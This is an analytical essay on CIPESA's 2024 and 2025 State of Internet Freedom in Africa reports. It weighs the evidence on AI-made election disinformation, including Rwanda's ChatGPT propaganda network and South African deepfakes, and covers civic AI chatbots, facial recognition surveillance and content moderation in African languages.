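# Juliet Nanfuka and CIPESA's State of Internet Freedom in Africa Reports on AI, 2024 and 2025

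## The two reports, how they were made, and Nanfuka's part

*State of Internet Freedom in Africa* is an annual report on digital rights, meaning human rights such as free expression and privacy as they apply online and to digital systems. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a think tank in Kampala, Uganda, publishes the report. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) Each edition has its own theme. The 2024 edition is about technology in elections, including AI, and the 2025 edition is about AI. Juliet Nanfuka, who works in research and communications at CIPESA, presented the 2025 edition in a launch article, but the report credits other people with the research and editing.

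CIPESA was set up in 2004 and describes itself as one of two centres that grew out of a British-funded programme on access to communications technology in Africa. Its *About us* page says it was created because a study for Britain's Department for International Development had found that a lack of easy, affordable and timely information was holding back technology policymaking on the continent. Its regional name is now out of date. According to the Mott Foundation, which funds CIPESA, its programmes have spread across Africa, and it has staff in Uganda, Kenya and Cameroon.

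Since 2014 CIPESA has also run the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa (FIFAfrica), a yearly conference where officials, activists, companies and researchers discuss digital rights and internet governance. CIPESA launches the report there. *OONI at FIFAfrica 2026* (Xynou, 2026) ranks the event among Africa's largest and most important digital rights conferences. Xynou attended for OONI, a group that measures internet censorship.

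### The 2024 and 2025 editions

CIPESA published the 2024 edition, *Africa's Electoral Democracy and Technology: Pitfalls and Promises*, in September 2024, a year in which at least 20 African countries had elections scheduled. It was the 11th in the series, according to CIPESA's *2024 State of Internet Freedom in Africa Report Unveils the Promises*. The report discusses AI mainly in connection with disinformation, which is false content spread to deceive, and CIPESA notes that few African countries had adopted AI to run or contest elections.

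Most of the findings in CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2024* (2024) are not about AI. The researchers start from a decline in democratic government, with coups, hereditary presidencies and weakened oversight bodies. They find governments using internet shutdowns, censorship, targeted surveillance and repressive laws against their critics, a combination they call digital authoritarianism. They cite the campaign group Access Now, which counted at least 17 shutdowns in nine African countries in 2023. They also find that the digital divide deepens political inequality, because rural and marginalised voters have less access to election information and debate when data and devices cost too much, infrastructure is poor and many people lack digital skills. On election technology, they report that Ghana, Namibia and South Africa made progress with digital tools for registering voters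 and for tallying and transmitting results, but that critics of the biometric systems used to verify voters in Uganda, Liberia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe say these have disenfranchised many people. The report came out before Ghana and Namibia voted at the end of 2024, so CIPESA could report that they had adopted the technology but not how it performed in those general elections.

A year later, CIPESA addressed AI directly in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), which looks at how AI affects digital democracy. Digital democracy here means the use of digital technology in elections, public debate and citizens' dealings with government. The report covers 14 countries: Egypt and Tunisia in the north; Senegal, Ghana and Nigeria in the west; Cameroon in the centre; Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda in the east; and Namibia, South Africa, Zimbabwe and Mozambique in the south.

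The researchers worked from four questions about AI, digital rights and civic space, which is people's freedom to speak, organise, protest and take part in public affairs. What value does AI have for digital rights and civic space in Africa? What are the main risks to both from how people design, deploy, use and govern AI? What is the state of AI regulation on the continent? What would it take to make AI governance effective, participatory and centred on human rights? Anyone can check the answer to the question about regulation, because laws are public documents. Value and risk are much harder to establish, and the question about governance requires a policy judgement as well as facts.

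The 14 countries differ so much that a single answer for all of them would mean little. According to CIPESA, 84.9% of Tunisians are online, compared with 19.7% of Mozambicans, so an AI-made video on social media or a government chatbot will reach a much larger share of the public in some countries than in others. The numbers need some care, because the text and the table do not always match. South Africa's internet penetration is 81.9% in the text but 78.9% in the table, and the text names Ethiopia and Rwanda as lowest for social media use, but the table puts Uganda below both. These are small errors, and CIPESA warns that such statistics are approximate.

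CIPESA has since launched a 2026 edition, at the close of the 13th forum, which ran in Mauritius from 28 September to 1 October 2026. According to CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* (2026), the new report's theme is digital public infrastructure, meaning the shared systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange on which public services increasingly depend. It covers 11 countries, all of which except Zambia were also in the 2025 report. In *Digital public infrastructure reshaping state-citizen relations in Africa, report warns*, Liang summarises the main concern as faulty records and technical failures shutting vulnerable people out of essential services. Winnie Kamau, writing for TalkAfrica, highlights a caution against ranking countries by digital development, since a country can do well on payments and badly on oversight. This is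 a change from 2025, when CIPESA used several published indices to sort countries into leaders and "laggards".

Jimmy Kainja, a senior lecturer at the University of Malawi and a contributor to the series, criticises its yearly change of theme. In *Africa's Endless Struggle for Internet Freedom Is Always in Motion, But Rarely Forward*, he warns of "thematic displacement", by which he means moving on to the newest global topic before making progress on the old ones. He asks how much a debate about algorithmic bias is worth in a country where journalists risk arrest for what they post. He wants the forum to keep discussing AI, but as a continuation of older struggles over access, surveillance and expression. Because the subject and the list of countries both change, the series also cannot be used to tell whether a given country's record on AI is getting better or worse.

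### How CIPESA gathered its evidence

Both editions are qualitative studies that combine the same three methods. For the 2025 edition, the team first reviewed literature, including research reports, official resolutions, policy statements and press coverage. It then compared national laws, policies and strategies that affect AI, and assessed how well they fit international human rights standards. Finally, it interviewed key informants, who were chosen for their knowledge and not sampled to represent a population. They included social media users and people from universities, civil society, government, the media, private companies and the tech community. CIPESA says it obtained informed consent, protected confidentiality, and checked its sources against one another.

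This is a reasonable way to map a new subject, and it can produce some well-supported claims. A review of legislation can establish whether a country has an AI-specific law, meaning binding legislation written to govern AI rather than a strategy, a guideline or a general data protection act. A well-documented case can establish that a particular fake circulated before a particular vote. Interviews are useful for finding practices that nobody has written about and explaining why an institution behaves as it does.

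These methods cannot show how common a practice is, how many people saw a piece of disinformation, or whether it changed any votes. CIPESA writes, for example, that AI-powered surveillance and opaque moderation by platforms have a "chilling effect", meaning that people keep quiet for fear of the consequences. Testimony can support that claim, but to estimate the size of the effect, researchers would need something like a representative survey or a comparison of similar places with and without the surveillance.

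CIPESA also gives few details of its method. It calls its literature review "systematic", which in academic use implies stated search terms and rules for which sources to include, but its methodology section has neither. The section also lacks the number of interviews, a breakdown by country, a reason for choosing these 14 countries and a scoring system. Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, does score countries. For *Internet Freedom in Africa Improved in 2024*, its analysts used 21 indicators to rate 17 African countries on a 100-point scale, with South Africa at 74 and Ethiopia at 27. Those scores cover internet freedom in general and still depend on analysts' judgement, but they let a reader compare countries and follow one over time (Zimbabwe lost three points that year), which CIPESA's reports do not.

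The 2025 edition draws partly on the 2024 one, so a claim that appears in both has not necessarily been confirmed twice. When CIPESA writes in 2025 that AI-generated posts could make disinformation easier to produce, for example, one of the two sources in the footnote is its own 2024 edition. CIPESA also campaigns on the subjects it studies. In October 2023, it joined other groups in giving recommendations on disinformation to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty. This does not make the research wrong, but it is a reason to check the original source for any case that is central to the argument.

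### Nanfuka's role and her own statements

CIPESA's team page lists Nanfuka as Research and Communications Officer. She has a journalism degree from Rhodes University in South Africa and a background in digital rights, media and market research. Her page on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website includes her 2022 paper on digital access and economic change in Africa.

Nanfuka does not appear in the acknowledgements of the 2025 edition, which list five editors: CIPESA's executive director, Wairagala Wakabi, and Edrine Wanyama, Lilian Nalwoga, Paul Kimumwe and Victor Kapiyo. They also list a researcher for each country (two for Ghana). Wanyama, a lawyer, also researched Uganda. The findings are the work of these editors and researchers. Nanfuka may have helped in ways that the acknowledgements leave out, but her documented contribution is the launch article.

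*2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications* is mostly summary, with some promotion ("landmark study"), but it shows what Nanfuka chose to emphasize. She gives the benefits of AI, from tax services to translation tools, a fair amount of room but puts politics first, presenting a country's political environment as crucial to how AI develops there. She says South Africa, Ghana, Namibia and Senegal, which do well on indices of freedom and governance, are more likely to set the standard, while Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Rwanda risk holding AI back or using it for repression.

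A few lines later Egypt appears again, beside South Africa and Tunisia, as a likely leader in AI because of its wealth and connectivity. Both statements can be true only if leading in AI and using it well are different things, and the indices in the report suggest that they are. Among the 14 countries, Egypt ranks first and Rwanda third on Oxford Insights' index of government readiness for AI, while Namibia, which Nanfuka named as a likely standard-setter, ranks third from the bottom. Her claim about democracy is best read as a forecast, because nobody at CIPESA measured whether AI has turned out better in the more democratic countries.

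Nanfuka starts her account of the dangers with elections and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made video, audio or images of someone saying or doing something they did not. (A misleading edit, or a real picture with a false caption, is a cheapfake and needs no advanced AI.) She calls AI-made falsehood "a pervasive and growing challenge", which is firmer than the report's executive summary, where the editors write of the "potential use" of such content for disinformation. She then turns to surveillance, but her example is of propaganda. Supporters of Rwanda's government mass-produced social media messages with large language models, the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT. The last harms she covers concern exclusion. AI tends to work badly in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train it on. Partly for that reason, automated content moderation, which platforms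 use to decide what to remove, limit or leave up, often misses local meaning. The remedies she relays include AI-specific laws and mandatory human rights impact assessments, which are studies, done before or during a system's use, of how it may affect people's rights.

Nanfuka has written about related subjects under her own name, and these pieces give a better idea of her views than the launch article does. In *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, she points to the mass of personal data that national identity systems and compulsory SIM card registration collect. She writes that many countries lack the structures to govern this data, which raises fears of data breaches and surveillance.

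Her article on disinformation, from the run-up to the 2024 elections, is more pointed. Nanfuka writes that in many instances governments "appear to be key instigators" of disinformation, though she also names opposition groups, activists and foreign agents. She gives AI a single phrase, about "more sinister tactics", in a list of difficulties that includes scarce fact-checkers and shrinking access to platforms' data. Her main examples are of governments using older kinds of power. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed accounts that promoted the ruling party, and the government retaliated by blocking the internet for five days and Meta's services for much longer. In Nigeria, the authorities used police powers against a journalist, who spent more than 135 days in detention after republishing a report about a governor's alleged criminal record. Nanfuka recommends better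 digital literacy, and national and regional strategies on which governments, civil society and platforms would collaborate. She does not explain how that collaboration would work where the government is the source of the falsehoods.

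## AI-made disinformation in African elections

The 2024 and 2025 editions of *State of Internet Freedom in Africa* give different impressions of how much AI has affected elections. In 2024, CIPESA found that AI had played a role in spreading disinformation, but "not to the level widely feared", and cautioned that nobody fully knew its extent or effects. In 2025, it called AI-generated disinformation "a present and growing threat" to electoral integrity and public opinion across the continent.

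Both statements can be true. The first compares what happened in one year with what people had feared, and the second is partly a warning about the future. The 2024 executive summary had also mentioned a "growing threat". The emphasis still matters for what an election commission should do, because if most false election content consists of old photographs with new captions, rules about AI will not cover most of it.

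Senegal provides some of the best evidence for the 2024 view. Before the March 2024 vote, according to CIPESA, people passed off old protest footage as new and circulated invented opinion polls, neither of which requires AI. The falsehood with the largest consequences may have been an unsubstantiated rumour, spread by two political parties, that two of the seven judges on the Constitutional Council had taken bribes to keep a candidate out of the race. President Macky Sall used it as a pretext to postpone the election by ten months, but the court overruled him. CIPESA does not attribute an effect that large to any AI fake.

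There is also a good argument for the 2025 view. AI has made fakes cheap to make, and one person can now produce varied messages in several languages without hiring writers. The fakes that researchers catch may be the clumsiest ones, so a low count may partly reflect poor detection. Some fakes also seem to deceive people who should be hard to fool. CIPESA reports that in February 2025 the top civil servant in Kenya's foreign ministry shared a deepfake of the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria talking about Kenya's role in peace diplomacy.

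CIPESA weakens its case, however, by mixing election fakes with unrelated ones. The same section of the 2025 edition includes a false story about Bill Gates launching "maggot milk", an advertisement for a fake hypertension cure, and an invented phone factory in Zambia, which is not one of the report's 14 countries. A list of incidents also cannot show growth unless someone compiled it the same way each year. The 2025 edition cites the 2024 edition for its general claim that political actors in Namibia and elsewhere had used AI to mislead the public, but the 2024 edition predates Namibia's vote.

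### Rwanda's ChatGPT network

The best-documented case in both editions is from Rwanda. *Old Despots, New Tricks*, by Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub in the United States, describes a coordinated network on X that used AI to promote President Paul Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front.

In The Conversation's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), Morgan Wack explained how they came across the campaign. At the end of May 2024, several news organisations published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation that included evidence about the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali. At least 464 accounts then flooded online discussion of it with pro-government messages. Many of the accounts had been active since January, and the network had posted over 650,000 messages in that time, or roughly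 eight per account per day.

Older networks of this kind mostly posted the same message from many accounts, and X's software could flag the duplicates. The Rwandan operators used ChatGPT to reword their messages, which made the posts harder to catch and took much less time than writing them by hand, according to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024). They added a range of hashtags to these posts, and sometimes changed the subject from criticism of Kagame to the football clubs that his government sponsors. CIPESA's 2024 edition is partly wrong to say that pro-Kagame networks reproduced text word for word. Wack writes that this network rarely did so, which set it apart from earlier ones.

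The researchers found the operators because the operators were careless. Some pasted their instructions to ChatGPT into public posts. One also included the chatbot's reply, which offered 50 ideas for thanking the ruling party, each to end with the same hashtag. Other clues were the coordinated use of hashtags and the timing of the messages. Most went out during office hours, with fewer at weekends, so the operators were probably posting as part of a day job. A more careful team could avoid most of these mistakes.

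VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) reports the study's finding that 52% of the network's content concerned the conflict in eastern Congo rather than the election, while 16% attacked Kagame's critics and the rest praised Kagame's record. The most common hashtag, a call to disarm a Hutu militia in Congo, appeared in over 145,000 posts. Several accounts began using slogans such as #ToraKagame2024 ("tora" means "vote") only in the weeks before the vote on 15 July.

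CIPESA and VOA both attribute all 650,000 messages to language models. In The Conversation, however, Wack gives that number as the network's total output and does not estimate how much of it AI wrote.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed up the Clemson findings. Its *Rwandan election content* (2024) contains the best evidence on whether the network's posts drew attention. The company banned a set of accounts in Rwanda that had generated at least thousands of tweets. None of the posts it found online had reached double figures for replies, likes or shares, and many had received none at all. At times, though, one of the hashtags was among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda, where people who followed none of the network's accounts could have seen it. Other users were posting the same hashtags, so the network was not solely responsible for the trend.

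None of this shows that anyone in Rwanda voted differently. Wack called the result a foregone conclusion because the authorities had expelled opposition candidates, and journalists and critics faced harassment or worse. Kagame had won over 98% of the vote in 2017. Africa Confidential reported that part of the intended audience was in neighbouring countries and Europe. Changing votes was probably not the main aim. Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence of Kagame's popularity, and their number made critics harder to hear, which harms free expression in a way that an election result would not show.

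Public exposure did not stop everyone involved. Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit* reports that an account Clemson had named later attacked South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, with images made by Grok, the AI built into X.

### South Africa in 2024

South Africa's election on 29 May 2024 was competitive, so a successful fake could have mattered more there. The African National Congress (ANC) lost its parliamentary majority for the first time since 1994. Fact-checkers had prepared for far more deepfakes than appeared. In Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), Kirsten Cosser writes that the organisation found a small number of fake videos of politicians and celebrities, some isolated AI images, and little sign of coordinated campaigns using AI.

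Most of the false information that Africa Check saw did not involve AI. People put false captions on real pictures, forged "leaked" memos and made up voting rules. One series of posts passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as a rally of uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party backed by former president Jacob Zuma. Cosser argues that the people who spread falsehoods were doing well enough without AI and had little reason to change.

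The AI videos that did circulate were crude, with stiff faces and robotic voices, and some still carried the watermark of the tool that had made them. But people viewed the videos hundreds of thousands of times. The best known shows Donald Trump urging South Africans to vote for MK. CIPESA called it both a deepfake and an altered clip of a 2017 interview in the 2024 edition, and a deepfake in the 2025 edition. These descriptions are compatible, since Alexander (2024), in *Trump backs South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe Party?*, traced the footage to a 2017 NBC interview and found that the artificial voice probably came from Parrot AI, a tool that imitates celebrities.

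Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, posted the clip on X, where it got more than 150,000 views. The Institute for Security Studies' *Disinformation, governance and the South African election* (2024) treats this as significant because an earlier investigation had identified her account as the main amplifier of a disinformation campaign. But DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024) points out that the post included several laughing emojis. At least two other users replied with their own Trump fakes, one endorsing the Inkatha Freedom Party and the other the Economic Freedom Fighters. Some viewers must have taken the clip as a joke, and nobody knows how many believed it.

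An older rumour, that officials count each non-voter as a vote for the ANC, was at least as persistent. DFRLab found it in posts from as early as 2011. The electoral commission denied it in 2019, and journalists and fact-checkers debunked it again in 2024, but it kept circulating throughout the campaign.

### Weaker evidence from Namibia, Kenya and Cameroon

Fakes much like South Africa's circulated during Namibia's November 2024 election. CIPESA, relying on a bulletin by a Namibian think tank, describes an AI-generated video of Joe Biden supporting the ruling party, Swapo, and its presidential candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah. Another video purported to show her collapsing, to suggest that she was old and unwell. Nandi-Ndaitwah won, but this doesn't establish that the videos helped or hurt anyone.

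CIPESA's account of Kenya mixes the 2022 election with later protests. It includes a fake recording of William Ruto admitting to corruption, but also doctored newspaper headlines and misleading polls, which are cheapfakes at most. One deepfake video claimed that a former election chief would open the commission's servers and that Raila Odinga had won. Such a video could damage trust in the result but could not have changed votes already cast. The better evidence on AI in Kenya concerns the protests. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) documents a suspicious network of accounts that promoted the government's finance bill and attacked its opponents.

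CIPESA's Cameroonian example is not reliable evidence, because the elections it describes did not take place. CIPESA writes that monitoring during "Cameroon's 2024 municipal elections" found over 50 instances of complex disinformation campaigns using AI images and deepfakes against opposition candidates. Its footnote cites a declaration from June 2023, which is too early to describe events in 2024. Cameroon also held no municipal elections that year. Cameroonians elected their municipal councillors in February 2020, and CRTV's *Mandate of municipal councillors extended* (2026) reports that President Paul Biya has now extended their term to February 2027. International IDEA had earlier recorded the government's decision to move the municipal and parliamentary elections from 2025 to 2026. The figure of 50 may belong to some other event.

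### Why counting fakes does not measure their effect

CIPESA's interviews and document reviews cannot establish how many people a fake reached or how much it influenced them. The share of election content that was fake is also unknown, because nobody has examined most of it. Even an accurate count of fakes would not measure their reach or influence, since many voters never see a given fake, some who see it do not believe it, and some who believe it would have voted the same way without it.

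Media Monitoring Africa (2025) reports that Real411, its platform for reporting false content, received over 285 complaints about misinformation and disinformation during South Africa's 2024 election. The organisation also reported that complaints rose roughly six-fold during the election period. The rise could mean that there were more falsehoods, or that more people had heard of Real411, which was then working with the electoral commission, Google, Meta and TikTok.

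View counts are a better measure, but they can overstate a clip's influence on voters, because one person can watch it several times and some viewers will be abroad or watching because they have heard it is fake. Likes and shares undercount the audience, since many people read a post without reacting to it. Researchers could learn more from the platforms' own data, but according to DFRLab, Meta and X have reduced outsiders' access to it.

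Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (2025) measured AI's influence indirectly. Its proxies included the spread of AI-made falsehoods, foreign interference and shifts in public trust, according to the summary in DGAP's *South Africa*. The study concluded that generative AI had played a limited role. This fits what the fact-checkers saw, but a proxy such as trust can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

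DFRLab says there is no evidence that AI changed the South African result, but it bases this on the content it examined, not on a study of how people voted. Before the election, the Oxford Internet Institute had considered a decisive influence unlikely because most deepfakes were easy to debunk and voters do not change their views easily. But fakes can do some harm even if nobody believes them. People who see many of them may come to distrust genuine footage, and Africa Check warns that politicians can exploit this by dismissing real events as AI.

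### Elections since September 2025

Cameroon held a presidential election in October 2025, after the 2025 edition came out, and there is usable evidence of AI in the campaign. Biya, who had been in power for almost 43 years, flew to Europe shortly before the campaign officially began. *Cameroon's Biya launches AI-powered re-election bid* (Atabong, 2025) reports that his team campaigned with AI-generated pictures. *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (OECD, 2025), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, reports that parties including the opposition Social Democratic Front used AI images to fake large crowds at their events. It also reports that the images misled voters, but the entry's summary is AI-generated, so this claim deserves some caution.

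An AI-made campaign picture is not always disinformation. In 2024, a small South African party posted AI images of a ruined and an ideal Cape Town, which few people could have mistaken for photographs. An AI image of a fake crowd is disinformation because it misrepresents how much support a party has.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. In Côte d'Ivoire, which also voted in October 2025, media experts were worried about false stories of violence and unfair campaigning, some of them AI-generated, according to RFI's *Fake News Flourishes As Côte d'Ivoire Heads Into Presidential Election* (2025). That report appeared the week before the vote, so it doesn't cover what happened in the election. For Uganda's January 2026 election, CIPESA had one early example, a doctored video from September 2025 in which President Yoweri Museveni seemed to plead with citizens to vote for him one last time.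 The original footage was of an event with Egypt's president. One clip from four months before the vote is very little evidence about the election itself.

The largest numbers come from Burkina Faso, where no election was at stake. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips that glorify the country's military leader, Ibrahim Traoré, with endorsements from pop stars and Trump. Nigeria, which votes in 2027, may be a better test of the warning about elections. The Nigerian fact-checkers at Dubawa have already found accounts experimenting with political deepfakes there. The Record reports that OpenAI found users asking ChatGPT for help with covert Russian interference campaigns in Africa, including questions about how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon. One plan had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. These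 were proposals, however, and don't show that any operation reached voters.

This evidence favours the 2025 edition's account of how AI is used. In South Africa in 2024, the typical fake was a clumsy celebrity video that people often shared as a joke. In Cameroon a year later, political parties were faking their own crowds with AI. AI content is probably growing across the continent, but this hasn't been measured. The 2024 edition's caution about the effect of AI still holds, because nobody has shown that an AI fake changed the result of an African election.

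### Fact-checkers' own use of AI

AI can also help fact-checkers. In the 2025 edition, CIPESA lists the Fact-Checking Coalition in Ghana, which voted in December 2024, among groups that use AI to monitor hate speech and disinformation, particularly around elections. It also cites fact-checkers in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Senegal who use AI tools and bots to automate part of their work and verify viral claims. This could save a small team a good deal of time, since the same false claim often appears in many posts. CIPESA still considers the measures against disinformation largely insufficient and expects them to struggle with the scale of what AI can produce.

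Exposing several of the fakes described above did not take advanced technology. Africa Check noticed that the lips in the Trump video did not match the words, then found the original interview with a reverse image search. Members of the public also helped by forwarding suspicious WhatsApp messages to the organisation.

Getting people to accept a correction is a separate problem. Africa Check made a TikTok video, presented by an "AI host" called Zanele, to counter the rumour that unused votes go to the ANC. In a comment quoted by DFRLab, one user asked how anyone could know whether Africa Check was genuine.

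## AI in public life and state surveillance across 14 countries

Fact-checking is one of several uses of AI that CIPESA considers good for civic space. In the 2025 edition, the editors call AI's impact "profoundly dualistic". AI helps people understand budgets, follow parliament and use public services in their own languages, but it also helps governments watch them. The editors are less clear about which effect is stronger. They write in the executive summary that AI offers "substantial positive value and some negative impacts", but say in the conclusion that the risks are overshadowing the opportunities.

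The editors' examples of AI's value include facial recognition cameras in Egypt and Kenya and predictive policing (using data to forecast crime) in Rwanda, but a few pages later they treat facial recognition as a threat to free expression. The same camera can help police find a missing child or identify everyone at a protest, so it matters who controls it and for what purpose.

### Chatbots and translators for citizens

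The best-documented civic tool is Kenya's Sauti ya Bajeti ("voice of the budget"), a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about public spending. CIPESA attributes it to the Machakos County government, but the Institute of Public Finance, a Kenyan think tank, runs it, according to the institute's *Terms of Use Sauti Ya Bajeti* (2025). The county is a partner that agreed to deploy it.

A company called ColMusk built the chatbot on a GPT language model, according to the Institute of Public Finance's *SAUTI YA BAJETI*. If a resident asks how much money is going to health, the chatbot writes an answer from budget documents the county has uploaded. Its designers also want users to be able to vote on spending priorities and report mismanagement.

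Machakos County hopes its budget chatbot will reach the many residents who work in neighbouring Nairobi and cannot attend public budget meetings, according to Open Government Partnership's *Launch an AI-Powered Budget Platform for Inclusive Governance*. Some people also expect transport money or refreshments for attending, and a chatbot avoids that problem too. The county aims to raise engagement by 50% among underrepresented groups and give 60% of residents easy access to key documents. The second target looks ambitious for a WhatsApp service because only 48% of Kenyans are online, though Machakos may be better connected than the country as a whole.

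CIPESA based its statement that the platform fosters transparency and accountability on this plan. The county scheduled its evaluation for December 2026, more than a year after the 2025 edition came out, so CIPESA was describing a hoped-for result.

In the Institute of Public Finance's *The Future of Social Accountability and the Role of AI* (2026), project officer Felix Masikonte describes how residents of Taita Taveta County used the tool to check on water projects. They linked location-tagged photographs to items in the county budget, which makes it harder for officials to dispute what they found. But Masikonte does not report that any project was repaired as a result, and writes that women in one village still walk miles for water although the county launched a project there in 2019/2020.

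The chatbot also depends on counties publishing their documents. Citizen groups told the Institute of Public Finance that many county websites did not work and that key budget documents were often missing or late (*Annual Progress Report January*, 2026). If the right document is missing, a chatbot has no source for its answer, and a language model may make up a plausible figure.

Bimi does a similar job in Nigeria. Oludiran and Odetayo explain in *Bimi Unveiled* that BudgIT, a civic technology group, launched it in 2025 for journalists, researchers, campaigners and ordinary citizens. Nigerian budgets can run to hundreds of unsearchable pages. Iseniyi writes in *How AI Is Rewriting the Story of Public Accountability in Nigeria* that before Bimi, a BudgIT analyst could spend a whole day on one detailed question. Bimi answers in seconds, which leaves analysts more time for investigations.

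Iseniyi, who writes for BudgIT, also reports a "significant increase in citizen participation" since the launch, but doesn't say how many people use Bimi or how often it is wrong. The article does give figures for training: BudgIT has taught data journalism to over 700 students, and AI and data skills to more than 1,500 "community champions" across Nigeria. BudgIT has done more than launch Bimi, but these figures don't show that anyone has used its answers to change how the government spends money.

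CIPESA offers evidence only that two other tools, Khaya and Hanzi, exist. Khaya is an open-source translator for Twi, Dagbani, Ga and Fante, all spoken in Ghana. Translation software learns from large numbers of matching sentences in two languages, so building it for a language with little written material online is an achievement. Hanzi, a WhatsApp chatbot from the Zimbabwean group OpenParlyZW, tells people what happened in parliament and how parliament works. It could help people who have no time to read the official record, but only 38.4% of Zimbabweans are online. CIPESA's source for Hanzi is OpenParlyZW's own announcement.

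Governments are launching chatbots too. Legit.ng's *FG, Meta Launch AI Chatbot 'GovGuide' to Help Nigerians Access Government Services* (2026) describes one that Nigeria's communications ministry introduced in May 2026 with Meta and others. People can speak or type to it in several Nigerian languages, which should help those who cannot read English well. The evidence of AI use in other public services is stronger, but some of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. For example, CIPESA reports that South Africa's tax service uses AI for 75% of its assessments, but its source is a post on Microsoft's blog.

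The clearest evidence of AI use in public life concerns general-purpose tools rather than special civic platforms. Research cited by CIPESA found that over 80% of journalists in South Africa use tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly, and 73% of journalists in Namibia use chatbots for work. During Kenya's protests of 2024 and 2025, people made AI images and animations to ridicule politicians and criticise government policy.

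### Facial recognition and self-censorship

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database for the closest match. Without a database, a camera can only record a crowd. If the police connect the camera to a national identity register with photographs, they may be able to identify people in the crowd without asking for their papers, and people who know this may decide to stay at home.

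CIPESA reports that Egypt, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe are among the countries expanding surveillance of this kind, often without adequate legal safeguards or public consultation. It is especially worried about Chinese-funded "smart city" projects, which use networks of cameras and software for work such as policing and traffic control. It lists nine African countries with smart city surveillance, but only Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda are in its study. CIPESA writes that governments already use the Chinese-funded projects to track opponents and suppress protests, but it does not describe a case. It also cites a reported plan by Uganda's government to monitor social media with AI before the January 2026 election, which is evidence only that the government intended to do so.

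The best evidence that surveillance changes people's behaviour comes from *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, a 2023 interview study in Uganda and Zimbabwe that CIPESA cites. The researchers found that state surveillance led people to censor themselves and made them unwilling to deal with people or organisations they believed the state was watching. It also eroded trust, which made it harder to form relationships, build networks and organise politically.

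Surveillance can harm people who are never arrested. If others avoid an activist because the state might be watching her, she loses allies and sources of information. The effect also depends on what people believe, so a camera that cannot recognise anybody may still keep people away from a protest if they think it can.

The study does not show how much of this fear is due to AI, because state surveillance can also mean informers and intercepted phone calls. Like CIPESA's own interviews, it also cannot show how common self-censorship is. Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) covers a report on 29 African countries by the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative. The report found that many governments had intensified surveillance, internet shutdowns and arrests, but AI is at most one part of that trend.

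CIPESA makes the role of AI harder to judge by including mobile phone spyware in its list of AI-powered systems. Its first example is the use of Pegasus against journalists and dissidents in Rwanda. Pegasus breaks into a chosen person's phone and gives the operator access to its contents, which does not require AI. This is at least as serious a violation of privacy as facial recognition, but the operator has to select each target, while facial recognition lets the police search through everyone who walks past a camera. Spyware also needs different remedies, since rules for AI systems would do little about phone hacking. Biometric identity systems are a mixed case, because a register of fingerprints and photographs is just a database, but the software that recognises people from it uses AI.

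### Moderation in languages that platforms neglect

Social media companies also affect what people can say. Their moderation software learns from posts that people have labelled as harmful or acceptable. Low-resource languages have few labelled posts, so the software makes mistakes. It can miss a threat that uses unfamiliar wording or remove a joke because it contains a word that often appears in abuse.

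CIPESA reports that during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, platforms failed to detect genocidal content in local languages, which helped it spread. It also reports that automated moderation in Kenya took down a disproportionate amount of legitimate political content, satire and activism.

A stricter filter catches more incitement but also deletes more satire, and a looser one does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, a platform needs better training data or more staff who know the language. CIPESA reports that Facebook's hub in Nairobi had far too few moderators who spoke Tigrinya and Amharic, so the failure in Ethiopia was due to understaffing as well as AI.

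CIPESA also cites a 2022 report that more than 90% of Africans have to switch to a second language to use key platforms. This figure concerns the languages that platforms support for users, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation. A company can offer menus in a language and still moderate content in that language badly.

The people who review posts and label data for AI often work in poor conditions. According to CIPESA, workers in Nairobi, Accra and the Ugandan city of Gulu earn less than $1.50 an hour and have to look at traumatic material. In Kenya, the new Data Labelers Association is campaigning for fair pay and mental health safeguards. This is primarily a workers' rights issue, but it probably affects free expression too, since an exhausted moderator is more likely to mistake a joke for a threat. Better conditions would make the work more valuable to the places where it is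 done. CIPESA presents Enlabeler, a South African labelling company, as a good source of jobs for young people.

### Bias from unrepresentative data

The same shortage of data causes problems outside social media. CIPESA reports that only 2.8% of the world's training datasets for computer vision use African faces. Facial recognition software trained on few African faces is more likely to confuse one person with another, so police who rely on it may arrest the wrong person.

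Zimbabwe agreed to give biometric data to two Chinese companies, CloudWalk and Hikvision, to train their facial recognition systems. If the software becomes more accurate as a result, fewer Zimbabweans will be falsely matched, but it will also be harder for anyone to protest anonymously. CIPESA calls for datasets that better represent Africans. In facial recognition, such datasets would protect people's rights only if there were also limits on who can use the software.

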